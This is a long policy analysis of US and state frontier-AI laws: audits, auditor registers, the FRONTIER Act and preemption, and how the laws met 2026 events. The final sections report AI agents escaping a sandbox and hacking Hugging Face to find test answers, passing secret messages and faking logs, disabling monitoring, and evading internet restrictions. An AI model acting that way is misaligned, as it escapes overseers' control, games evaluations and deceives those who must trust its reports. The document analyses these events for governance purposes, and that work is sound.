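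The audit still fills a large gap in California's law. When the company in the earlier example broke its framework, California's Attorney General would probably have needed an employee to reveal the test score, whereas an Illinois auditor would find it in the company's records. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a shift from relying only on what developers write about themselves to independent verification.

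The auditor could also catch a company that loosened its framework after a release and backdated the change. But if the company cut its margin the day before the release, followed its own update procedure and published the change within 30 days, the auditor would probably have no deviation to report.

### How a weak threshold passes the audit

A compliance audit checks whether a company followed its own rules. In the inequality *r* − *m* < *T*, the auditor checks that the company estimated the risk *r* and the effect of its safeguards *m* as promised, and that it went ahead only when *r* − *m* was below *T*. Determining whether *T* is low enough to protect the public would require an audit of the threshold itself.

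Section 10 of the Illinois law requires an audit only "of compliance with the requirements of this Section". Those requirements oblige the company to describe the thresholds "used by the large frontier developer", but they do not set a level for any threshold. The auditor's recommendations are also limited to ways of "ensuring compliance". An auditor may still criticise a threshold, but the law does not require the company to hire an auditor who will do so.

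Suppose that two invented companies both use the simulated-attack test from the EU example. The careful company is the one from that example.

| | Careful company | Lax company |
|---|---|---|
| Score at which the framework restricts access | 60%, with a 10-point margin | 95%, with no margin |
| New model's score | 53% | 88% |
| Who gets the model | 40 security companies | Everyone |
| Mistake | Staff forgot to vet one of the 40 | None |
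| Auditor's finding | A deviation, if the auditor considers it material | Substantial compliance |

The lax company's auditor confirms that staff ran the test before release, recorded the score, compared it with 95% and published the required documents. The company passes because it followed its framework in full. Anyone who compared only the two audit summaries might conclude that it was the safer company, although it released a model to the public that completes far more attacks.

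A compliance audit might not reveal that the 88% is too low. If the company's testers used poor tools, the model's real ability could be above 95%. The auditor would have to report the poor tools if the company had promised better ones in its framework, but not if the framework left the choice of tools to the testers.

The auditor comes closest to judging the risk itself when checking compliance with the ban on misleading statements. If the lax company said that its model posed no serious cyber risk, the auditor could question that statement. But the ban exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. The company could also say only, and truthfully, that the model had scored below its threshold.

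The same limit affects whistleblowers. The act protects safety staff who report dangers to certain listed people, but the auditor is not on the list. The act also amends the state's general Whistleblower Act to protect any employee who discloses a violation of the AI act in good faith, without restricting whom the employee may tell. An employee who tells the auditor that the developer broke a promise therefore seems to be protected, but one who says only that the promise was too weak has no violation to disclose.

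There is a reasonable case for letting developers set the threshold. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can. An auditor can check a company's promises against its records, but has no agreed figure for how much cyber risk is acceptable.

In June 2026, Anthropic nonetheless proposed a more ambitious rule, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). An independent evaluator would have access to a developer's most capable models and state in a published review whether it disagreed with the developer's assessment of each major risk. A draft federal bill would likewise have auditors assess whether a framework is adequate. Under either rule, the lax company's auditor would have to address the 95% figure.

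### California's register and its voluntary verifiers

California dropped audits of frontier developers from SB 53, as New York did from the RAISE Act, and still does not require them. But on 9 September 2026 Governor Newsom signed two laws about auditors.

AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors. From January 2029, only registered auditors may sell or conduct audits of the internal controls a company needs to comply with state AI law. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) requires auditors to submit their qualifications and methods, but sets no examination or minimum skill standard for registration. The state must also publish a disclaimer that registration is not an endorsement.

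The stricter rules in California's law apply to the audit work. A registered auditor may not evaluate a system it helped to design, or assign anyone who had a major role in the audited activities while employed by the company in the past 12 months. The report must disclose what the auditor could not examine, so readers would learn if a developer had refused access to a model. Anyone can report misconduct, and the state can remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the Attorney General. Illinois has no comparable sanction for a careless auditor. Accounting firms can satisfy many of California's requirements by following their own profession's rules.

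The AB 1405 register probably does not cover audits that a company commissions only for Illinois. Auditors have to list the California laws they work under, so "state law" seems to mean California law. An auditor hired in both states would have to register.

California's SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, creates a more select group of auditors, called independent verification organisations, which the state designates as experts in assessing the risks of AI systems. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from McNerney's office, gives January 2028 as the deadline for certifying them. The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) sets that date only for the application requirements and the criteria, so the first designation could come later. Working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies will help the state identify standards.

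Developers do not have to hire one of these organisations. One incentive is that an audit under a standard identified through SB 813 counts as relevant but not conclusive evidence in a lawsuit over harm from an AI system. An organisation that assesses a developer's risks could say that a threshold is too high, but the developer could ignore that opinion.

The bill as it stood in June 2026 came closer to setting a public standard for the threshold. It would have created a state commission to write "advanced safety standards". Auditors applying them would have considered whether a system's risk was "appropriate", given its purpose, its foreseeable misuse and the severity and likelihood of harm. The standards would still have been voluntary, but the lax company could not have passed an audit under them by citing its own 95% figure. The final law includes neither the commission nor this test.

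### Whether audits will raise standards

Supporters expect outside checks to raise standards over time. Omidyar Network (2026), a philanthropic group, backed AB 1405 and SB 813 as complementary measures. It argued that the state should set goals such as safety and security while qualified experts verify whether AI systems meet them. Anthropic wrote in 2024 that the right standards were not yet obvious and that the way to find them was to try a testing regime and collect evidence.

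The Illinois act requires a framework to describe how the company incorporates national and international standards. If a company commits to following a standard and its later editions, and a later edition is stricter, the next auditor will check the company against the stricter edition. Published reports would also let researchers compare companies. But companies can choose which standards to commit to, and they can drop a commitment that becomes inconvenient.

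Yearly audits might even encourage vagueness. California's law already rewards vague promises, and an auditor who reads the company's records makes precise ones riskier.

Critics doubt that anyone is ready to audit AI developers. In a letter opposing an earlier version of AB 1405, the California Chamber of Commerce and three technology associations called the field of AI auditing "virtually non-existent" and said it lacked standard procedures, rules of professional conduct and enough resources for complex audits. The objection also applies to Illinois, where auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards". Auditors of frontier models have no standards as well established as those for financial audits, so two of them could disagree about whether the same deviation is material. Illinois auditors could borrow California's criteria, which are due by the day the Illinois audits begin,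 but the Illinois act does not require this.

The other danger is capture, meaning that auditors come to serve the companies they are supposed to check. Few companies are large enough to need an Illinois audit, so losing one client could cost a specialised auditor much of its income. The act does not stop a developer from replacing an auditor after an unfavourable report, or limit how many years the same auditor may stay. Earlier versions of California's AB 1405 barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after an audit, but the final law bars individuals from seeking or accepting one only while they are working on the audit.

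METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack shows that even a non-profit evaluator can depend on a developer. METR used about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models, which OpenAI provided free, according to Senator Jerry McNerney's office. The model METR used was from the same family as one that had taken part in the attack. This does not show that METR softened its findings, but an evaluator that cannot afford such an inquiry without the developer's help will find it hard to continue if the developer withdraws it. Illinois law does not specify whether free access counts as a financial interest.

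Past audits offer some support for the optimists. The California committee recalls that American Airlines supplied other airlines with a booking program in the 1980s, and that an audit found it listed American's own flights first even when they were longer or more expensive. The government then wrote rules against the bias. But American's president had openly defended the practice, so an audit that only checked the program against the company's own policy would presumably have found nothing wrong.

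Illinois could also move from audits to public rules. From 2029, its emergency management agency must report to the legislature every year and may recommend changes to the act, which could include minimum standards for thresholds. The agency will have to base any recommendations largely on reports that the developers have redacted.

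## The FRONTIER Act in the US Congress and its effect on state laws

Congress could override much of what California, New York and Illinois have enacted. Such an override is called preemption, and it rests on the clause of the US Constitution that makes federal statutes supreme over state law. A federal law can set a ceiling, which bars states from demanding more than it does, or a floor, which allows stricter state laws. Even when a federal statute has no preemption clause, courts will set aside a state rule that a company cannot obey without breaking the federal one. No federal statute yet displaces the three state acts, but the White House and members of both parties have worked on one since 2025.

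### From an executive order to a three-year freeze

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). President Trump then tried to restrain the states without Congress by signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The order directed a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and barred states with "onerous" AI laws from receiving part of the money in a $42.5 billion federal broadband programme.

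An executive order cannot preempt a state law by itself. The task force has to persuade a judge that the law violates the Constitution or an existing federal statute, and a state can keep its law and lose the money. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order, and SB 53 took effect on schedule. Attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia objected to the federal push. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) described the push as stalled in the courts by June.

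Political pressure worked better in Utah. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, had proposed HB 286, which resembled SB 53 but also required child protection plans for large chatbots. On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to Utah's Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The letter had no legal force, so it could work only if legislators cared what the administration thought. Utah's Republican voters apparently did not hold the bill against Fiefia, who beat a sitting state senator in a June primary by 69.5% to 30.5%.

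In March the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". On 4 June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft. It would have barred states for three years from "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, while letting them regulate how people use the models. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a document from Trahan's office saying that the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". The draft did not distinguish federalizing these laws from preempting them. The federal duties on transparency and audits would also have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them.

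Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the draft turned the existing floor into "a federal ceiling". On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states, including Fiefia, wrote to oppose the freeze, predicting that technology companies would use the freeze in court against other state measures. Their fear was reasonable, because a rule on how a chatbot treats children, for example, may also affect how its developer trains it.

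### What the FRONTIER Act would require

The sponsors then moved the draft's safety provisions into a separate bill, which they introduced on 23 July as H.R. 9925. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would apply to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as the state laws. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could raise this threshold but not lower it. If better algorithms let a company train a dangerous model with fewer operations, only Congress could bring that model under the law.

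The bill has three tiers of duties. Every frontier developer would have to publish a transparency report for each new model and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The bill defines an incident more broadly than the state laws do, including unauthorised access to a model's weights and loss of control of a model, whether or not anyone has been hurt.

A developer counts as large if, over the previous three years, it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. This would cover heavily funded start-ups that the states exempt because their yearly revenue is below $500 million. A large developer would have to write, publish and comply with a frontier AI framework, register every year and, as in Illinois, hire an independent auditor to check its compliance.

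The strictest duties begin at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over three years. A very large developer would also have to retain an independent verification organisation licensed by the Under Secretary. At least every six months, the organisation would assess whether the framework and safeguards are adequate and send its report to the government and the developer at the same time. It could lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to be unsafe, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice.

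To judge adequacy, the assessors would ask whether a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. If *B* stands for those benefits, weighted by their probability, the test in the report's earlier notation is

*r* − *m* < *B*.

The developer's own threshold *T* no longer appears. If the invented company that set its limit at 95% were very large, showing that its model had scored only 88% would not satisfy its assessor. If it were merely large, it would face only the compliance audit, which it would pass as it did in Illinois.

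Still, the test is very different from a red line because it sets no fixed maximum for risk. A company that expects its model to cure diseases could justify a greater risk of mass casualties than one selling a model for office work. Nobody has a reliable method for estimating either the risks or the benefits.

The bill also does not expressly forbid the release of a model that fails the test. The developer has 14 days to tell the assessor what it has done or intends to do about the recommendations, and the assessor then has a week to give an opinion on whether this is enough. Both steps would inform the Under Secretary, but both could happen without the developer changing anything. The bill directs the Under Secretary to write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action". A strict Under Secretary might use these rules to make recommendations binding, although the phrase appears in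 a list of rules for the assessors.

### What would be left of the state laws

Section 9(b) of the bill would bar states from adopting or enforcing any law that "imposes new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning third-party audits, incident reporting, or transparency about catastrophic risks. The sponsors narrowed the preemption after the June draft but also made it permanent.

The effect on existing laws depends on the word "new". If it means obligations that a state creates after the federal act, SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 would survive. A LessWrong essay, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, describes the section as stopping states from passing new laws. If "new" means additional to the federal duties, the existing acts would largely be preempted. The sponsors evidently intended this, because the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep.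 Lori Trahan says the clause is aimed at statutes such as these three. A court might give more weight to the text than to a summary. Even if "new" refers to when a state creates the obligation, the Illinois audit would be a difficult case, because the legislature has already enacted the duty but it does not begin until January 2028.

On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised bill with floor preemption, under which more protective state laws would remain in force. She had not released the full text by the end of the month. The table compares the likely effect of the three versions, using the sponsors' reading of Section 9(b) for the second version.

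| State provision | June draft | FRONTIER Act, July | Trahan's outline, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frameworks and transparency reports (all three states) | Displaced for three years | Displaced | Stricter parts survive |
| Incident reports (all three states) | Displaced for three years | Displaced | Displaced where the federal duty is stricter |
| Registration (New York and Illinois) | Probably displaced for three years | Probably displaced | Probably displaced, as the federal duty is stricter |
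| Yearly compliance audit (Illinois) | Displaced for three years | Displaced | Unclear |
| Whistleblower protections (California and Illinois) | Replaced by federal ones for three years | Survive | Survive |

State whistleblower protections would survive the July version of the FRONTIER Act because Section 9 does not list them among the state rules it would preempt. The July version contains no such protections, although the June draft did. New York's RAISE Act also has none, so employees there would have no whistleblower protection under either act.

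It is less certain that the act would preempt California's requirement that developers comply with their own frameworks. Section 9 covers the "disclosure" of a developer's policies, so California could argue that it may still punish a company for breaking a framework published under federal law. The company would answer that Congress had created its own penalty for the same conduct. State attorneys general who opted in to receive reports could in any case sue under the federal act. They could seek up to $1 million for each day of a violation, as well as an injunction, which SB 53 does not provide.

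On the sponsors' reading, the July version could also end California's framework duty up to a year before the federal replacement began. Section 9 has no delayed start, but developers would have a year after enactment to publish their federal frameworks.

Floor preemption would avoid that gap if state duties stayed in force until stricter federal ones began, but someone would have to decide which law is stricter. The Illinois auditor checks more duties than the federal one, including the ban on misleading statements, but the federal auditor has an express right to access a company's staff and systems. The outcome may depend on whether a court compares whole laws or single provisions. California's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk would probably survive, because the federal version covers only false statements a developer knowingly makes in a transparency report.

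Neither version clearly prevents a state from banning the release of a model that poses an unreasonable risk, as SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act would have done. Such a ban falls outside the three areas in Section 9(b): disclosure, audits and incident reporting. Developers would presumably argue that it interferes with the federal scheme. They could point out that the bill expressly preserves state rules on the use of AI only if those rules put no obligations on developers over a model's release.

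### Who could stop a model

Section 8 would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", defined as one that is present or impending. No state official has this power under the three acts. The Secretary's decision would not depend on the company's own thresholds. An assessor who found such a risk would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours.

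The Secretary could first issue a provisional order on preliminary evidence, without warning if the danger left no time for it. The order would last at most 45 days, and the developer could demand a hearing at which the Secretary would have to show adequate evidence. A final order would need written findings and expire after 90 days, but the Secretary could renew it repeatedly if new findings supported renewal. Courts could not review a provisional order until a final one followed, except on constitutional claims. An order would normally extend to modified versions of the model and later models trained substantially on the model's outputs, so a developer could not evade it by making a copy.

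A company that disobeyed an order could face a penalty of $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could face up to ten years in prison. But the Secretary would not have to issue an order, even after a referral, because the bill says only that the Secretary "may" do so. Section 8 would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk.

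Rival bills would block a model's release on different grounds. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy. It would bar developers from releasing an advanced model without taking part, with penalties of at least $1 million a day for violations. Developers would have to give the department the information it requests, but they would not need a good test result to release a model.

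Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran's AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to have a kill switch. It would also let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown when a system caused certain catastrophic incidents, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Section 8 could apply earlier, since the Secretary of Commerce would not have to wait for an incident.

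Only the proposals on superintelligence come close to a red line. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would bar the release of superintelligent AI, apparently regardless of safeguards, but would pause advanced AI development only until a federal agency exists to protect the public. Its definition of superintelligence includes the abilities to accelerate AI research, to enter secured systems without authorisation and to keep operating when a human tries to shut it down. Representative Ro Khanna's planned Human Control Over AI Act would prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement (AI that designs more capable AI), but also only until Congress had put guardrails in place.

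By contrast, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, a draft by the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn, would preempt state laws on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. But it would also impose many federal duties, as Mondaq's *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act* explains.

### The voluntary alternative and the next Congress

While these bills were pending, the administration chose a voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Nobody can enforce the accord in court, and it does not displace any state law. A company could therefore abandon the accord's audit without a penalty, but from 2028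 it would still need an audit under the Illinois act if that act applied to it.

The technology industry wants uniform rules. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group headed by Matt Schruers, estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Most of that sum is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and the group's own economist assumed that faster adoption. CCIA also counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025, but very few of them concern catastrophic risk. The three frontier acts largely copy one another, so they are a poor example of a patchwork. Schruers has a better point about audits. He said at a panel on 1 December that lawmakers must first define what an audit measures and against which standards (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

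At the same event, Fiefia proposed that the federal government handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines and that states handle children's safety, deepfakes and fraud. Most of HB 286 would then be a federal matter. He still plans to reintroduce the bill, arguing that states have acted because Congress has not. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections, which would leave states less reason to add their own.

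Safety groups opposed the June draft more firmly than they did the FRONTIER Act, which followed it. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, an AI auditing institute, praised the act's narrower preemption and strong audits but still wanted changes to the text. Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, also backed the bill. In July, Trahan's office published praise from nine organisations, which did not include CCIA.

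In September, Obernolte still hoped for a committee hearing in November and a full House vote in December, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The elections on 3 November changed the negotiations. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, and in an exit poll 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Politico reported that Trahan might advance her revised bill without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026). Her version would add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement.

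The current Congress ends in early January 2027 and unfinished bills expire with it, so the sponsors will probably have to start again. The new House majority can pass a bill on its own, but most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Trahan needs some Republican senators. She also needs either Trump's signature or enough Republicans to reach the two-thirds of both chambers required to override a veto. But floor preemption gives up the uniform standard that the White House asked for. Neither Fiefia nor Butler expected a comprehensive law within a year.

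Scott Wiener, the author of SB 1047 and SB 53, will be a new member of the House. He proposes independently verified federal safety standards, with fines for violating them. States may act sooner. Democrats gained full control of six more state governments in November, and unless Congress passes a law first, no federal statute will stop those states from copying the laws of California, New York or Illinois.

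## What the laws did when developers reached their own thresholds in 2026

Legal duties to have risk thresholds were first tested by real events in 2026. Anthropic gave up its promise to pause, a watchdog accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework, and OpenAI released a model that had reached the highest danger level in that framework. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Most of the evidence concerns California's SB 53, because the New York and Illinois duties had not yet taken effect and the European Commission could not enforce its rules until August.

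### Anthropic removes its promise to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to stop if it could not make a model safe. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless safeguards would keep the risk acceptable. An older, blunter sentence, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with its own safety procedures.

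In version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), published on 24 February, Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training or postpone releases when a model's abilities outran its safeguards. Firstpost reported that the company confirmed it would "no longer abide by its commitment" and cited heightened competition and a lack of effective regulation. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, says Anthropic now thinks some of its old commitments make sense only if other companies match them, so it turned some of them into recommendations for the whole industry. These include a demanding standard for protecting a model's weights against theft. Anthropic also introduced Risk Reports, which assess the company's overall risk, and a non-binding list of safety goals.

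According to GovAI, Anthropic did not weaken any of its existing safeguards. However, it no longer promises to stop if a future model needs stronger safeguards than it can provide.

Under SB 53, a developer has 30 days to publish and justify a change to its safety policy. Anthropic published its new policy and its reasons on the same day. It argued that safety promises make sense only if competitors match them. That argument apparently satisfies the act, although Anthropic had ruled out a similar excuse in its 2023 policy.

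SB 53 may not have applied to the change. Anthropic calls the policy a "voluntary framework", and the act holds a developer only to the framework it publishes to comply with the act. A company can keep a more ambitious voluntary policy alongside the legal one. If the promise to pause was only in the voluntary policy, Anthropic could have dropped it without telling anyone and still complied with California's framework rules.

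In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the person who led the rewrite defended it by arguing that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The post also accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders nonetheless thought the company had broken its word, and some concluded that all AI companies' safety commitments are worthless.

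The critics' complaint about trust is fair, but it would not help them under SB 53. California Attorney General Rob Bonta does not appear to have objected publicly.

Anthropic's later changes included new oversight that no law required. In April, the company let the Long Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of its Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that rates AI companies on safety, found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had, like Anthropic, weakened or abandoned their promises to pause, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

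### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, about five weeks after SB 53 took effect. In the *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card*, the safety report released with it, OpenAI treated a model it was launching as High in cybersecurity for the first time. It did so as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model had reached that level.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, then accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework and therefore SB 53. Nolan (2026) explains in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the framework requires safeguards to prevent models with High cyber capability from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

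OpenAI replied that it needed these safeguards only if a model combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently for long periods), and that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy. It did not claim to have the safeguards. The company conceded that its framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the system card. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, found no ambiguity in the same documents and pointed out that OpenAI could have updated the framework before the release.

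Even on OpenAI's reading, the evidence was weak, because OpenAI admits that it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests and the judgement of its own experts. The Midas Project objected that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI also handled doubt inconsistently, assuming the worse case when it was unsure about the model's cyber capability but the better case when it was unsure about autonomy.

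The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but would not confirm or deny an investigation. The state does not seem to have announced any finding since. To win a case, it would have to persuade a court that the Midas Project's reading of the framework was right, or prove that the model had an ability that nobody can measure reliably. SB 53 makes a company's promises enforceable, but the state would find it hard to win a dispute like this one when the company wrote the promise loosely and also runs the tests.

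Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, thought the alleged violation was especially embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little of a company that writes its own plan.

### OpenAI releases a model at its Critical level

The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex concerned the High level in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. Under the framework, OpenAI may not release a High model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. For a model at the next level, Critical, OpenAI must also have sufficient safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

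On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in a coming model, Astra. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stronger controls, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). After more tests, it placed Astra at the Critical level on 1 September. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the model, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later.

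OpenAI's rule requires better safeguards for a "Critical" model but does not forbid one, so this does not look like a breach. OpenAI did add safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that it limited the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. Other safeguards look for malicious users and for unauthorised actions by the model. If they flag an action in ChatGPT, the user may have to review it, while a task that runs through another company's software stops. OpenAI warned that the safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity.

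The invented company in the earlier example also kept its dangerous model and raised *m* by restricting access. Unlike that company, OpenAI gave the general public a version of its model, which OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) described as the most capable it had ever broadly deployed.

Whether OpenAI obeyed its framework depends on how well the safeguards work, and "sufficiently minimize" has no numerical definition. It also depends on when Astra reached the Critical level. If the model had the ability weeks before the August tests revealed it, OpenAI was developing a Critical model without the safeguards its rule requires. OpenAI could argue that the duty begins only once it has found the capability, but then a developer that tests rarely would owe fewer safeguards.

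SB 53 required OpenAI to follow its framework and to publish a summary of its risk assessments when it released Astra. As a signatory of the EU Code, OpenAI also had to explain to the AI Office, by the day it put Astra on the European market, why the risks were acceptable. Neither California nor the EU required approval for the release, and neither is known to have challenged it.

OpenAI was also rewriting the framework while it applied it. It announced the rewrite on 18 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). There is no sign that it loosened the Critical level for Astra. But if it had done so in late August, SB 53 would have let it publish the change several weeks after the launch.

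### Why the Hugging Face break-in was not a reportable incident

In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks and confined the models to a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only link to the outside was a service that fetched software packages. According to KQED, the agents found an unknown flaw in this service, moved through OpenAI's research network to a machine with internet access, and broke into Hugging Face, partly with stolen credentials. They had reasoned that Hugging Face might store the answers to the test. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control of the agents only when Hugging Face told it about the attack.

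SB 53 defines a critical safety incident much more narrowly than the everyday sense of "safety incident", which would cover the break-in. Three of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident require death, injury or a catastrophe, so only the fourth, deception by a model, could apply. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) tests the break-in against each condition of that definition. The table adds what investigators found later.

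| Condition | Reasons to think the break-in met it | Reasons to doubt it |
|---|---|---|
| The model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring | Agents left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs | They may only have used every available means to solve the task |
| This happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour | OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking, not deception | It still happened during a test with the filters off |
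| It demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk | Hundreds of agents attacked a real company without human direction | Nobody was hurt and the financial damage was limited |

When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The faked logs that METR's inquiry revealed in August make the first condition easier to satisfy. The law excludes only tests designed to elicit the deception, so KQED overstates the exclusion when it reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running.

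The third condition is the main obstacle, because the act reserves the word "catastrophic" for mass casualties or damage above $1 billion. The act must mean something more specific than a general increase in risk, since nearly every improvement in a model's abilities raises risk in that sense, as Arnold and Llerena point out. So it isn't enough to argue that agents able to break into Hugging Face could do far more harm to a hospital network or a bank.

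At a California Assembly hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, said that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. He spoke two weeks before METR published its findings. His office later told Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable, so it does not seem to have changed its position.

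Under the state's interpretation of SB 53, OpenAI had no duty to report the break-in. The company disclosed the attack publicly on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion without knowing who was behind it. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had been in contact with law enforcement and other authorities, but that is not the same as filing a report under the act. Even a formal report would have given the state little information, because the act requires hardly more than the date and a short summary.

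Scott Wiener believes SB 1047, his vetoed bill, would have covered the attack. The New York and Illinois laws would not have closed the gap even if they had been in force, because they use California's definition.

Another of OpenAI's discoveries may fit the definition better. In early October the company reported that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable the monitoring itself, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). If agents did this deceptively during ordinary work, the first two conditions would almost certainly be met. Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI reported it to the state, because California will not publish even anonymised information about incidents until 2027.

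### Pauses that no law required

OpenAI stopped several kinds of work in the following weeks. On 18 August it said it had paused reinforcement learning for its latest models for two weeks, Axios reported. In this part of training, which was intended to prepare the models for release, a model earns rewards for completing tasks. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August.

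A longer stop followed in September. After an agent in a training run evaded internet restrictions, OpenAI announced that it would pause all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

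No law compelled any of these decisions. SB 53 does not give any official the power to stop a training run or a release. The European Commission had its new powers by then, but it had only asked questions, and GPT-6.1 Astra had never reached the European market.

The law may have indirectly influenced the August pause. OpenAI's framework required safeguards during the development of a Critical model, and SB 53 required OpenAI to follow its framework. Continuing with Astra without those safeguards would have risked a penalty of up to $1 million. That sum is trivial for OpenAI, but a public finding that it had broken its own safety rules would have harmed it more. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributed the urgency to the break-in and the evidence about Astra.

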